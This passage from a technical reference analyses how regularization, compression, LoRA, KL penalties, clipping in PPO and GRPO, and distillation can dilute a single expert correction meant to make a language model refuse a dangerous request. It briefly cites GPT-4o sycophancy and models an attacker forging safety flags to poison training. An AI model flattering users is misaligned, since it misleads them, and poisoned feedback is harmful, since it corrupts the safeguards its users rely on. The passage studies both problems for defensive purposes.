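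OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when user trials look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch checks.

How well this works depends on how often the testers are right. Lambert notes that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that relying on such impressions feels risky. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but its account omits how often testers doubted an update that turned out to be fine. Without that number, outsiders cannot estimate how many good updates the new policy would delay.

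## Regularization

Most training includes some regularization, which pushes a model to be simpler or closer to the reference model. Regularization is meant to keep the model from fitting accidents in the data, such as wrong labels, but it can also leave an expert's comparison with little effect, even if the comparison reaches the training data with its label intact.

### Weight penalties

The oldest form of regularization adds a penalty for large parameters:

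objective = average loss over n examples + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²

Here w stands for the parameters, ‖w‖ for their overall size and λ for the strength of the penalty. If the loss is convex (it never curves downwards), the penalty strictly limits what one example can do. Suppose no example's gradient is larger than L. The argument then takes three steps:

1. At the best parameters, the gradient of the whole objective is zero.
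2. Replacing one example takes away a gradient of size at most L/n and adds another. The gradient at the old solution is now at most 2L/n.
3. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, so the gradient grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from the new minimum.

The new solution therefore cannot be far from the old one:

distance moved ≤ 2L / (λ × n)

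The same bound applies when an example is removed. With L = 1, n = 100,000 and λ = 0.0001, the solution moves by at most 0.2. If the model's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the input vector has norm at most 1, no score changes by more than 0.2. Raising λ to 0.001 lowers both limits to 0.02.

Suppose this score is the logarithm of the odds that the model refuses. To raise the refusal rate from 1% to 90%, the score must rise by 6.8. A rise of 0.2 only raises the rate from 1% to 1.2%. By this bound, the developer would need at least 34 comparisons like the expert's at λ = 0.0001 and at least 340 at λ = 0.001. One comparison could be enough only if λ were below about 0.000003.

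The bound is the same for every example, but the penalty does more harm to rare kinds of case. A feature that handles one kind of case adds the same penalty however often that kind occurs, but it reduces the average loss more when there are more examples of that kind. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the probability that the model ends up giving to the right answer, assuming that each kind has its own feature and that the model would otherwise be undecided between two answers.

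| Examples of the kind among 100,000 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 51% |
| 100 | 84% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 84% |

These figures are only a guide for neural networks, because their loss is not convex and fine-tuning usually stops long before it reaches a minimum. Language models mostly use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. With η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1, 1,200 steps shrink the parameters by about 0.01%, so weight decay probably has little effect on a correction in such a short run. It matters more in long runs with high learning rates.

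#### Rare words under weight decay

Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained language models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews and varied the weight decay. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the average training loss from 0.051 to 0.068. When they averaged the loss so that every distinct token counted equally, it rose from 0.066 to 0.163. Most of the increase was on tokens that appeared only a few times, and a developer who watched only the ordinary average would have missed it.

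The damage was smaller than these losses suggest. With every token weighted equally, accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 98.7%, so the models still predicted nearly all the rare tokens in their training data, but less confidently. At a more usual weight decay of 0.1, the equally weighted loss was 0.070, hardly more than with no weight decay.

Models can also neglect rare tokens for reasons other than weight decay. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) trained a small language model on artificial data whose true probabilities were known. With a common setting of the Adam optimizer and no weight decay, the model gave rare tokens probabilities below their actual frequency. The bias was slightly smaller with weight decay. Adam speeds up learning on rare tokens compared with plain gradient descent, but this does not guarantee that the model learns the right probabilities for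 them.

#### A link to memorization

Feldman proves that the mean memorization score, averaged over random datasets, equals the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. The same is true if both the score and the gap are defined with loss instead of accuracy. Any regularizer or other change that narrows this gap must therefore lower memorization on average.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the gap in loss shrank steadily as pretraining weight decay increased. It also cites Bordt and colleagues (2025), who showed that weight decay can make a model forget individual benchmark questions from its training data. The identity concerns only the average, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular correction was among the examples that lost influence.

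Feldman shows that a small gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, which developers usually describe as a success, can be misleading. In his extreme case, where half the data consists of outliers that never come up again, the standard theoretical bounds on the gap would lead a developer to fit no singletons at all, because the bounds must hold even if every singleton is a worthless outlier. Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data avoids this mistake, but one missed correction changes that accuracy too little to affect the choice.

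### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training before the model has fitted all of its data. Models fit common patterns first because many examples push the parameters in the same direction at almost every step. Huang and colleagues found that their language models learned the most frequent tasks first, both among invented tasks and among arithmetic tasks that occurred naturally in the text.

If the developer in the running example stops training after one pass instead of three, the model trains on the expert's comparison once instead of three times. If the developer stops halfway through the first pass, there is a 50% chance that the model never trains on the comparison. The validation loss, which developers use to decide when to stop, mostly reflects common requests and may level off before the model has learned to handle rare ones.

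### Compression

Developers often compress a trained model to make it cheaper to run. Pruning removes some of the model's parameters, and quantization stores parameters with fewer digits. Compression can erase a correction that the model learned during training.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared groups of 30 image classifiers with and without compression. Removing 90% of the parameters lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 72.6%. Relative to the average, 637 of the 1,000 classes gained or lost significantly. A few classes had large losses, while the gains were smaller and spread over more classes.

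Pruning changed the majority prediction for about 10% of the test images. The uncompressed model was right on only 40% of a sample of these images. In a study with 85 people, participants judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. They found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. Pruning therefore changed predictions on both rare cases that a model should learn and errors that it should forget. In Feldman's theory, this same mixture makes singletons hard to deal with. Feldman cites this line of work as evidence that limits on memorization harm small groups more.

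Some of the uneven effect of compression was probably due to chance. With the significance test that Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected even if compression did nothing, and only 68 appeared affected after 30% of the parameters were pruned. Storing parameters as 16-bit numbers left accuracy almost unchanged but still altered the majority prediction for about 2,000 images, compared with 5,100 after 90% pruning. Quantization to 8 bits did much less uneven harm than heavy pruning.

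#### Compressed language models

*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on text with two older kinds of language model. On two datasets of labeled documents, pruning changed predictions in common and rare classes alike, so class frequency was a poor predictor of which documents would be affected. The distance between the model's prediction and the recorded label during training was a better predictor. For BERT, a language model from 2018, pruning changed the majority prediction for up to 80–100% of the training examples with the largest distances. An expert's correction that contradicts the model's usual behaviour would have a large distance, and so would a mislabeled example.

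Results from newer models suggest the opposite. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Before compression, the models were about 30 percentage points more accurate on well-known subjects. After moderate compression, they were still more accurate on well-known subjects but had kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones. With one kind of pruning, the share kept for obscure subjects was 23 to 40 points higher than the share kept overall. With 4-bit quantization, the two shares differed by at most about 5 points.

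This is good evidence that compression doesn't always erase rare knowledge first. It may be weaker evidence about corrections that a model has only just learned. A model that answers few questions about obscure facts correctly may have learned those few facts unusually well, or may have gotten some answers right by chance, and such answers can remain correct after compression. The pattern was also less consistent on a second set of questions.

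Even mild compression turned 22–35% of previously correct answers on the main test into wrong ones, and the models often remained fairly confident in the new answers. A developer should therefore test a safety correction on the compressed model that users will get.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which saves memory and also acts as a regularizer. LoRA freezes each matrix of parameters and learns a change to it that is the product of two thin matrices:

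new matrix = old matrix + α × B × A

If the original matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows, which makes the rank 16. Together, B and A have about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the original. This limits how the model can change, so it has less room to store individual examples.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and checked how often their output copied the training text. When each text appeared 20 times in the data, more than half of the output of a fully fine-tuned model paraphrased a training text. With LoRA, the rate of copying stayed near zero. Wang and Li used the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one, so the LoRA models may have copied less partly because they learned less. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated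 Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA reduced memorization of medical records by up to a factor of ten with almost no loss of accuracy. The reduction was larger for Llama 2 than for Mistral, a model of the same size.

The evidence is more encouraging for learning to refuse than for copying text. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on datasets of refusals. LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and even a rank of 1 was enough. The models kept most of their reasoning ability, which full fine-tuning tends to damage.

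A low rank can still be too restrictive for complicated behaviour. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) tried to teach models multi-step procedures, such as booking travel, and LoRA failed at every rank from 16 to 128. An expert's correction could fall between simple and complicated behaviour. Refusing is simple and the model can already do it, but telling the dangerous family of requests from similar harmless ones may require a more complicated change. All of these studies used whole datasets, so they don't show how much LoRA weakens the influence of a single comparison.

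### The penalty for departing from the reference model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main regularizer is the KL penalty, which keeps the new model close to the reference model. Lambert derives the model that achieves the best possible balance between reward and penalty:

optimal probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to 1. The proof rewrites the training objective as the KL divergence between the new model and this distribution, apart from a constant. That divergence is smallest when the two are identical.

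Suppose that all refusals get one reward and all dangerous answers get another. Z then cancels out of the odds:

odds of refusing = reference odds × exp(reward gap / β)

In the running example, the odds of refusing have to rise from 1:99 to 9:1, a factor of 891. The natural logarithm of 891 is 6.8, so the reward gap has to be 6.8 × β. The table, calculated for this reference, compares three starting points.

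| Refusal rate of the reference model | Gap needed for 90% | With β = 0.1 | With β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 11.4 × β | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 6.8 × β | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 3.0 × β | 0.30 | 1.5 |

The penalty makes it harder for training to raise the probability of answers that the reference model rarely gives. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same problem in training for reasoning, where a correct but rare line of reasoning gains probability only in proportion to its initial probability.

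But the penalty does not cap the influence of any one example. The formula depends on the size of the reward gap, and a gap from one comparison has the same effect as an equal gap from a thousand. One comparison could therefore change the model's behaviour completely if training on it made the reward model score refusals far enough above other responses.

#### How large a gap can one comparison produce?

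With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.68 is enough, which means the reward model predicts a 66% chance that a person would prefer the refusal. With β = 0.5, the predicted chance has to be 97%.

If the reward model were convex and had a weight penalty of λ = 0.0001, one comparison could widen the gap by at most 0.2. If there were no gap at first, this would raise the optimal refusal rate from 1% to 6.9% with β = 0.1 and to 1.5% with β = 0.5. Real reward models are usually less constrained. According to Lambert, most have no regularization beyond their ordinary loss.

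That loss still makes large gaps hard to reach in a few steps. As in DPO, the comparison's gradient has a weight of 0.5 when the scores are equal, but the weight falls to 0.34 at a gap of 0.68 and 0.03 at a gap of 3.4. The reward model trains on the expert's comparison at most three times, so a gap of 0.68 looks far more achievable than one of 3.4. If the reward model initially prefers the dangerous answer, training must first reverse that preference.

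Lambert describes a modified loss from Meta's Llama 2 that could help. It subtracts a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores before computing the loss, and the margin is larger when raters consider one answer much better than the other. At a gap of 3, a margin of 3 raises the gradient's weight from 0.05 to 0.5, so training on the comparison keeps widening the gap. An expert could then give a correction a larger margin by rating the refusal as far better.

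A developer can measure the gap by training the reward model with and without the comparison, then using both versions to score refusals and dangerous answers to several rephrased requests. This takes much less compute than repeating reinforcement learning. The result would still be an upper estimate of the correction's effect, because training usually stops before it reaches the optimal balance.

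DPO uses the same β, but its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers compare. Training can therefore lower the probability of the dangerous answer without making the refusal more likely, and the model may then give a different dangerous answer. Lambert describes a version that adds a term that rewards giving the preferred answer a high probability.

#### When the penalty protects a correction

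The penalty also helps preserve corrections that the reference model has already learned. Suppose earlier training raised the refusal rate to 90%, and the reward model now scores the dangerous answer one point higher than the refusal. With β = 0.5, the optimal refusal rate falls to 55%. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.04%. Because a strong penalty protects old corrections but makes new ones harder to learn, developers have a reason to teach a correction before they freeze the reference model.

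Reinforcement learning may preserve what a model has already learned, even without a penalty. Lambert recounts experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models learned a series of tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning improved at least as much on each new task as models fine-tuned on demonstrations, and they forgot much less.

### When regularization helps rare groups

Most of this evidence suggests that a developer who cares about rare cases should regularize less. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) provides the best counter-evidence. It shows that strong regularization can greatly improve results for the group on which a model performs worst, if the training objective also changes.

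The Waterbirds dataset contains 4,795 training photographs of water birds and land birds. Most water birds appear against water, so a model can do well on average by using the background. Only 56 photographs show water birds on land. Another dataset, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, which the model has to classify by hair colour. Its smallest group is the 1,387 photographs of blond men.

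Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with a method that minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

worst-group objective = largest of the groups' average losses

The table shows test accuracy on the worst-off group.

| Dataset and regularization | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
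| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard regularization, the networks were large enough to fit nearly every training photograph, so the training loss was close to zero for every group, including the worst. The new objective therefore had little to improve. It made no difference on CelebA, although it raised accuracy on Waterbirds by about 17 points. The networks had memorized the small groups' photographs but did poorly on new ones.

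Strong regularization prevents the model from fitting the training data perfectly, so it has to get some examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. Under the average loss, misclassifying a group of 56 photographs out of 4,795 adds little to the loss, and accuracy on the worst-off group fell even on the training data, to 36% with the weight penalty and 7% with early stopping. Under the worst-group loss, the model has to work for the small group too. Because it can no longer memorize the photographs, it generalizes better to new cases from that group. Average accuracy fell by only one to three points with early stopping.

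The result held only partly for text. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, early stopping with the worst-group loss raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%. A stronger weight penalty did not help and sometimes made results worse.

For a safety correction, this suggests regularizing the model and treating the dangerous family as a separate group in the objective, much as one might give verified corrections more weight. The method needs group labels during training, so the developer would have to know which examples belong to the family. The smallest group in these experiments had 56 examples. Even with that many, the regularized Waterbirds model's accuracy on the group was 15 points lower on new photographs than on training photographs. For the largest group, the difference was one point.

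A family with a single comparison would probably generalize even worse. It would also dominate training whenever its loss was the highest, so a false flag could harm the model as much as a true one could help it.

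## Clipping in reinforcement learning

The penalty for departing from the reference model affects the final result of reinforcement learning, while clipping affects how quickly training reaches it. Clipping limits how much the model gains from changing a token's probability in one round. Speed matters for the expert's correction because training may use the flagged request only a few times.

### The probability ratio

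Reinforcement learning for language models runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the program saves a copy of the current model. The copy generates a batch of answers, and the program trains the main model on them for several gradient steps. Unlike the copy, the reference model stays the same in every round.

Each token in an answer has an advantage A, which is positive if the answer scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the start of the round:

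r = token's current probability / its probability at the start of the round

Training then maximizes the average over tokens of:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and ε is usually 0.2. As long as clipping has no effect, the token's gradient is proportional to r × A. The gradient drops to zero in two cases:

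- The advantage is positive and r has risen above 1.2.
- The advantage is negative and r has fallen below 0.8.

If a token has moved the wrong way, its gradient remains, so training can still reverse the change.

Schulman and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks and scored it on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best result. Training scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, though the score was negative because of a single task. Replacing clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence from the old copy scored at most 0.74.

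PPO trains a second model to predict the expected reward. GRPO, a later method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoids this by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing them with each other:

A = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO uses the same clipping as PPO.

### Rare tokens reach the limit first

A limit on proportional change restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a report from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, compares a token with a probability of 1% to one with a probability of 90%. With ε = 0.2, the rare token stops receiving upward gradient at 1.2%. The common token's limit would be 108%, so it can never reach it. In the report's experiments, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%.

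In the running example, suppose that the reward model has learned the correction and that the model's first token decides whether it refuses. If every round raises the refusal's probability by a factor of 1.2, getting from 1% to 90% takes:

ln(90) / ln(1.2) ≈ 25 rounds

If training uses the expert's request in only three rounds, the refusal rate reaches 1.7%. These figures, calculated for this reference, assume that each round stops exactly at the limit and that no other prompts affect the refusal.

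Clipping can't guarantee that a token stays within its range. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, explains that clipping limits the incentive to change a probability, not the ratio itself. Every ratio is 1 at the first gradient step of a round, so clipping has no effect on that step, and it does nothing for a developer who takes only one step per round. A large first step can carry a token well past its limit, and gradients from other tokens can also keep moving it.

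### Keeping rare tokens in training

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes this problem in the Chinese company MiniMax's training of a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. The original model rarely produced these words, so their ratios rose sharply after the first update, and clipping then excluded them from later updates. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates on each batch of answers, so a token excluded after the first round contributed nothing to the other 15.

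MiniMax's replacement, CISPO, caps the weight on a token's gradient without removing the gradient:

token's gradient = min(r, cap) × A × gradient of the token's log probability

With a cap of 1.2, CISPO gives a token whose probability has tripled a weight of 1.2, whereas PPO gives it a weight of 0 if its advantage is positive. When MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on a competition exam in half as many training steps.

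With the expert's correction, CISPO would let the refusal rate keep rising past 1.2% within one round. It would also let a rare answer keep becoming more likely when the reward model scored it too highly, so it protects less against bad rewards than PPO does.

DAPO makes a smaller change, raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaving the lower one at 0.8. In the running example, this reduces the number of rounds needed from 25 to 19, and three rounds would bring the refusal rate to 2.1%. In DAPO's tests, the higher limit raised accuracy on the exam from 36% to 38%. MiniMax found the higher limit less effective than CISPO in its own set-up.

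Rare tokens can also get too weak a push without reaching a limit. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) points out that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so r determines which tokens get the largest push. If other examples lower the refusal's probability from 1% to 0.5% during a round, its weight falls to 0.5 even though it now needs a stronger push. The paper found that setting all these weights to 1 hardly changed final accuracy and made training steadier. Its method inverts the weights for tokens with positive advantages, so tokens whose probability has fallen get a larger push.

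### A hard clip in distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another model's probabilities for each next token. Developers sometimes clip the distillation loss. Although this loss has no probability ratio, clipping it has a similar effect on rare corrections to clipping the ratio in reinforcement learning.

In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) studied this with a model that labels news text as propaganda or not. The student received only the text, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, also received the correct label. The two agreed on nearly every token except the label.

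The experiments started from a published training method that caps each contribution to the loss at a threshold of τ = 0.06, to stop differences in style from dominating. Above the threshold, the loss is flat, so the gradient is zero. On label tokens, the disagreement reached about 90 times the threshold, and clipping kept only 0.8% of the total disagreement. In one run that started from a fine-tuned model, 150 training steps corrected 6 of 1,326 test answers and made 6 correct ones wrong.

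Kmainasi and colleagues replaced the hard cap with a soft one:

- Hard clip: min(ℓ, τ)
- Soft clip: τ × log(1 + ℓ/τ)

The soft clip multiplies the gradient of ℓ, the contribution to the loss, by 1 / (1 + ℓ/τ), which shrinks as ℓ grows but never reaches zero. With τ = 0.5, it raised the score on English text from 0.449 to 0.692, while a hard clip at the same threshold left it at 0.448. With no clip, the score was only 0.460, so some limit was useful.

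The same method could teach the student the expert's correction, using a teacher that has read the expert's note. If the teacher refuses with 99% probability and the student with 1%, ℓ is about 4.5. A hard clip would remove the resulting gradient, while the soft clip with τ = 0.5 would keep about a tenth of it.

A soft clip isn't always better than a hard one. On competition mathematics, the hard clip raised accuracy from 34.2% to 41.9%, while the soft clip raised it only to 39.8%. The large disagreements there were mostly about style, so the hard clip removed little of value. Even with the soft clip, distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the correct labels, so a developer who already has the expert's label may not need distillation.

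### Behaviours that training never samples

Clipping matters only if the model produces a refusal in the first place. At a refusal rate of 1%, the chance that a group of eight answers includes at least one refusal is:

1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%

In the other 92% of groups, every answer is dangerous. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request. If training uses the request three times, there is a 79% chance that no refusal appears, even with a perfect reward model. A group would need 230 answers to have a 90% chance of including a refusal.

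DAPO discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and samples other prompts until the batch is full. This was its most valuable change, raising accuracy on the exam from 42% to 50%, but it would usually discard the expert's request.

#### Groups that miss the rare answer

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, describe a less obvious problem. A group can contain both good and bad answers, and so change the model, while missing one rare kind of good answer. If μ is the probability of any good answer, τ the probability of the rare kind and N the group size, the chance of this is:

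(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Suppose the model clearly refuses 1% of the time, gives a vague but harmless answer 30% of the time, and helps the rest of the time. If the reward model scores both safe answers equally, 41% of groups of two would train the model without including a clear refusal. This share rises to 87% for groups of eight, then falls to 28% for groups of 128. Training on such groups makes vague answers more likely and can make clear refusals rarer.

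Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. They measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 70.5%. After GRPO with groups of 8, it solved 64.1%, even though its accuracy on a single attempt had risen from 10.9% to 37.3%. With groups of 2 it solved 75.0%, and with groups of 32 it solved 70.1%.

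Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies a group's advantages by (1 − share of correct answers)^γ. With γ = 0.5, a group with seven correct answers out of eight gets a weight of 0.35, and a group with one correct answer gets 0.94. Prompts where success is rare therefore contribute more of the training signal. The table shows the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, without and with this weight.

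| Model | GRPO | DAPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% → 70.3% | 69.3% → 72.5% | 73.2% → 76.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1% → 76.0% | 76.1% → 76.4% | 75.3% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.9% → 63.4% | 54.2% → 62.3% | 58.0% → 59.7% |

The weight helped in all nine cases. DAPO and CISPO beat plain GRPO on the two Qwen models but not on Llama, so changing the clipping may not help every model. For Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a penalty for departing from the reference model scored 72.0% on this measure, slightly better than F-GRPO, but had lower accuracy on a single attempt.

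F-GRPO can't help when no refusal appears, because any weight multiplied by an advantage of zero is still zero.

#### Supplying the answer from outside

The developer could instead have the expert write a refusal and add it to the group, but it is hard to decide how to weight text that the model would almost never write itself. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *AIPO*, where they let a model request advice from helper models partway through an answer and then trained it on the helpers' words as well as its own.

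They could not easily compare the two models' probabilities, so they set the helper's probability to 1 for every token it wrote. Each token's gradient is then weighted by the probability that the trained model gives that token. A token with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.01, so it barely changes the model. This problem comes from AIPO's weighting, not from PPO's clip.

The remedy is to set a minimum weight. For example, a minimum of 0.1 would make the gradient of a token with a weight of 0.01 ten times larger. In training by Liu and colleagues, 21% of the helpers' tokens were below the chosen minimum at the start, and 7% were by step 100. Training without the minimum lowered accuracy on all eight of their benchmarks by 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points.

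Their results also suggest that a model can learn from outside text to do things it never manages alone. When the model trained on the helpers' words, the number of tasks per batch on which every attempt failed fell from about 150 to 45. That number stayed near 150 when the model could read the words but did not train on them, and it levelled off near 130 under ordinary GRPO.

### What carries over to safety

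Apart from the work on propaganda, these language-model experiments trained models on reasoning tasks, mostly mathematics, and none tested refusals. The formulas for clipping and sampling depend only on probabilities and rewards, so they apply equally to a refusal with a probability of 1%, but the size of the gains may be different for refusals.

A word like "However" can appear in answers to thousands of prompts, so it gets many chances to become more likely even if it is heavily clipped. The refusal in the running example is trained on only one request, but its probability might still rise faster if the model already refuses similar requests, since training on those could raise the refusal's starting rate above 1%.

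Success also means something different for safety corrections. A model that refuses 1% of the time has a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 256 attempts, so it would score well on the measure that Plyusov and colleagues used. But it would still give dangerous help to nearly every user who asked for it. In this setting, the measure mainly indicates whether further training could sample the refusal and reinforce it.

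### How the size of a reward gets lost

When a refusal does appear, GRPO gives it a strong push. Suppose that one answer in a group of eight refuses and gets a reward of 1, while the other seven get 0. The average is 0.125. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the usual formula for the standard deviation, which comes to 0.33 here. The advantages are:

- Refusal: (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ 2.6
- Each dangerous answer: (0 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ −0.38

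In a group split evenly between the two, a refusal would have an advantage of only 1. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A single answer that the reward model scored too highly gets the same boost.

A larger advantage brings the refusal to its clipping limit in fewer steps but doesn't change the limit. After that, the seven dangerous answers still contribute, since making them less likely makes a refusal more likely. But their gradients are tiny because the model already gives such answers a 99% probability. If refusing and helping are the only two options, the combined gradient from the seven is about 1% as large as the refusal's was before clipping. Clipping the refusal therefore removes almost all of the training signal toward refusing for that round.

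Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about severity. If the refusal's reward were 1,000 instead of 1, the advantages would still be 2.6 and −0.38. When every answer in a group is either a refusal or equally bad, GRPO computes the same advantages whether the reward model scores the bad answers as slightly worse than a refusal or as catastrophic.

Early game-playing agents had a similar problem. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) traces the practice of limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 back to at least DQN, an agent from 2015 that learned to play Atari games. The limit let developers use the same settings for games that award points on very different scales, but it also made a penalty of 1,000 points count the same as a penalty of 1. The practice still worked well enough because players can do well in many Atari games by collecting points often, whatever their size.

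*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced PopArt, a method that made it possible to train without clipping rewards. PopArt tracks the typical size and spread of the values that the agent is learning to predict, and rescales them to a standard range. In the game Time Pilot, an agent with PopArt learned to go straight for a mothership worth many points.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on 57 games without reward clipping. With PopArt, its median score was 101% of a human player's, compared with almost zero for the same kind of agent without it. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested PopArt on a simple game with all rewards multiplied by 1,000. The agent scored 0.996 with PopArt and 0.002 without it. When the rewards were a thousand times smaller than normal, PopArt made no difference.

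PopArt replaced reward clipping in these agents, though clipping was still common in Atari research in 2021. Because PopArt rescales all of a game's values together, a penalty of 1,000 still has far more effect than a penalty of 1 in the same game. GRPO preserves differences in size only among answers to the same prompt, so a catastrophic answer to one request may have no more effect than a clumsy answer to another.

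## Giving verified corrections more weight

A developer can calculate the loss and gradient of every example, but neither shows whether a surprising example is an important correction or a mistake. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, pointed out that two common ways of weighting examples contradict each other. Methods for wrong labels favor examples with a low loss, which are more likely to be labeled correctly, while methods for rare classes favor examples with a high loss, which are more likely to be rare. They argued that when a dataset has both problems, there is no well-defined way to weight the examples without a small set known to be right. Robust aggregation has the same problem when an honest minority's updates look like an attack. Resolving these cases requires information from outside the data, such as who supplied an example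 and who checked it.

### When to act on a single flag

As the earlier comparison of harms showed, even a flag that is probably wrong can be worth acting on. If missing a real danger costs K times as much as a false alarm (a needless refusal), the developer should act when the flag's chance p of being right satisfies:

p > 1 / (1 + K)

The developer should act on flags that are more likely right than wrong when K = 1, and on flags with more than a 1% chance of being right when K = 99.

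This rule is for flags that would make the model refuse. If a flag would make the model help with something it now refuses, wrongly acting on it does K times as much harm as wrongly ignoring it. The threshold is then K / (1 + K), or 99%. A developer should therefore demand much more evidence for corrections that loosen a model's behaviour.

A low threshold is easy to exploit. If an attacker submits 98 forged flags for every genuine one, each flag has a 1.01% chance of being right, and a developer with K = 99 acts on them all. The 98 false alarms then cancel almost all the benefit of the genuine flag. If the attacker submits 200 forged flags for every genuine one, the chance falls below the threshold and the developer ignores the genuine flag too.

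An influence limit would have weakened all these flags equally. If the developer loosens the limit, identity checks and a second reviewer have to provide the protection instead. The table, calculated for this reference, starts with 99 forged flags for each genuine one. It assumes that identity checks stop 95% of forgeries and no genuine flags, and that the reviewer confirms 90% of genuine flags and 5% of forged ones.

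| Flags | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| All flags | 1% |
| Flags that pass the identity check | 17% |
| Of these, flags the reviewer confirms | 78% |
| Of these, flags the reviewer rejects | 2% |

Even the rejected flags are above the 1% threshold, so the second reviewer's veto should not be final. A rejection would justify ignoring a flag only if the reviewer missed fewer than about 5% of genuine dangers. An ordinary rater would miss far more, so the second reviewer needs the same specialist knowledge as the first.

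### Higher limits for trusted sources

Once the developer has verified a correction, the simplest way to give it more weight is to raise its clipping threshold. In the running example, per-example clipping at 1 cuts the correction's contribution to the batch average from 0.08 to 0.004. A threshold of 20 for the expert's records would restore the contribution to 0.08 and keep the limit of 1 for all other records. Multiplying the correction's loss by 20 would not work, because clipping would cut the larger gradient back to 1.

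The expert's limit should still be finite. Someone who steals the expert's account could contribute as much to a step as 20 ordinary examples at their limit.

#### Individual privacy budgets

In differentially private training, a higher limit also weakens the expert's privacy, so the expert has to agree to it. Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023), in *Have it your way*, developed two ways to give each person a separate privacy budget. Their Sample method puts records with larger budgets into batches more often. Their Scale method gives those records a higher clipping threshold:

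person's threshold = average threshold × σ / σ_person

Here σ is the noise multiplier that training actually uses, and σ_person is the one that this person's budget calls for.

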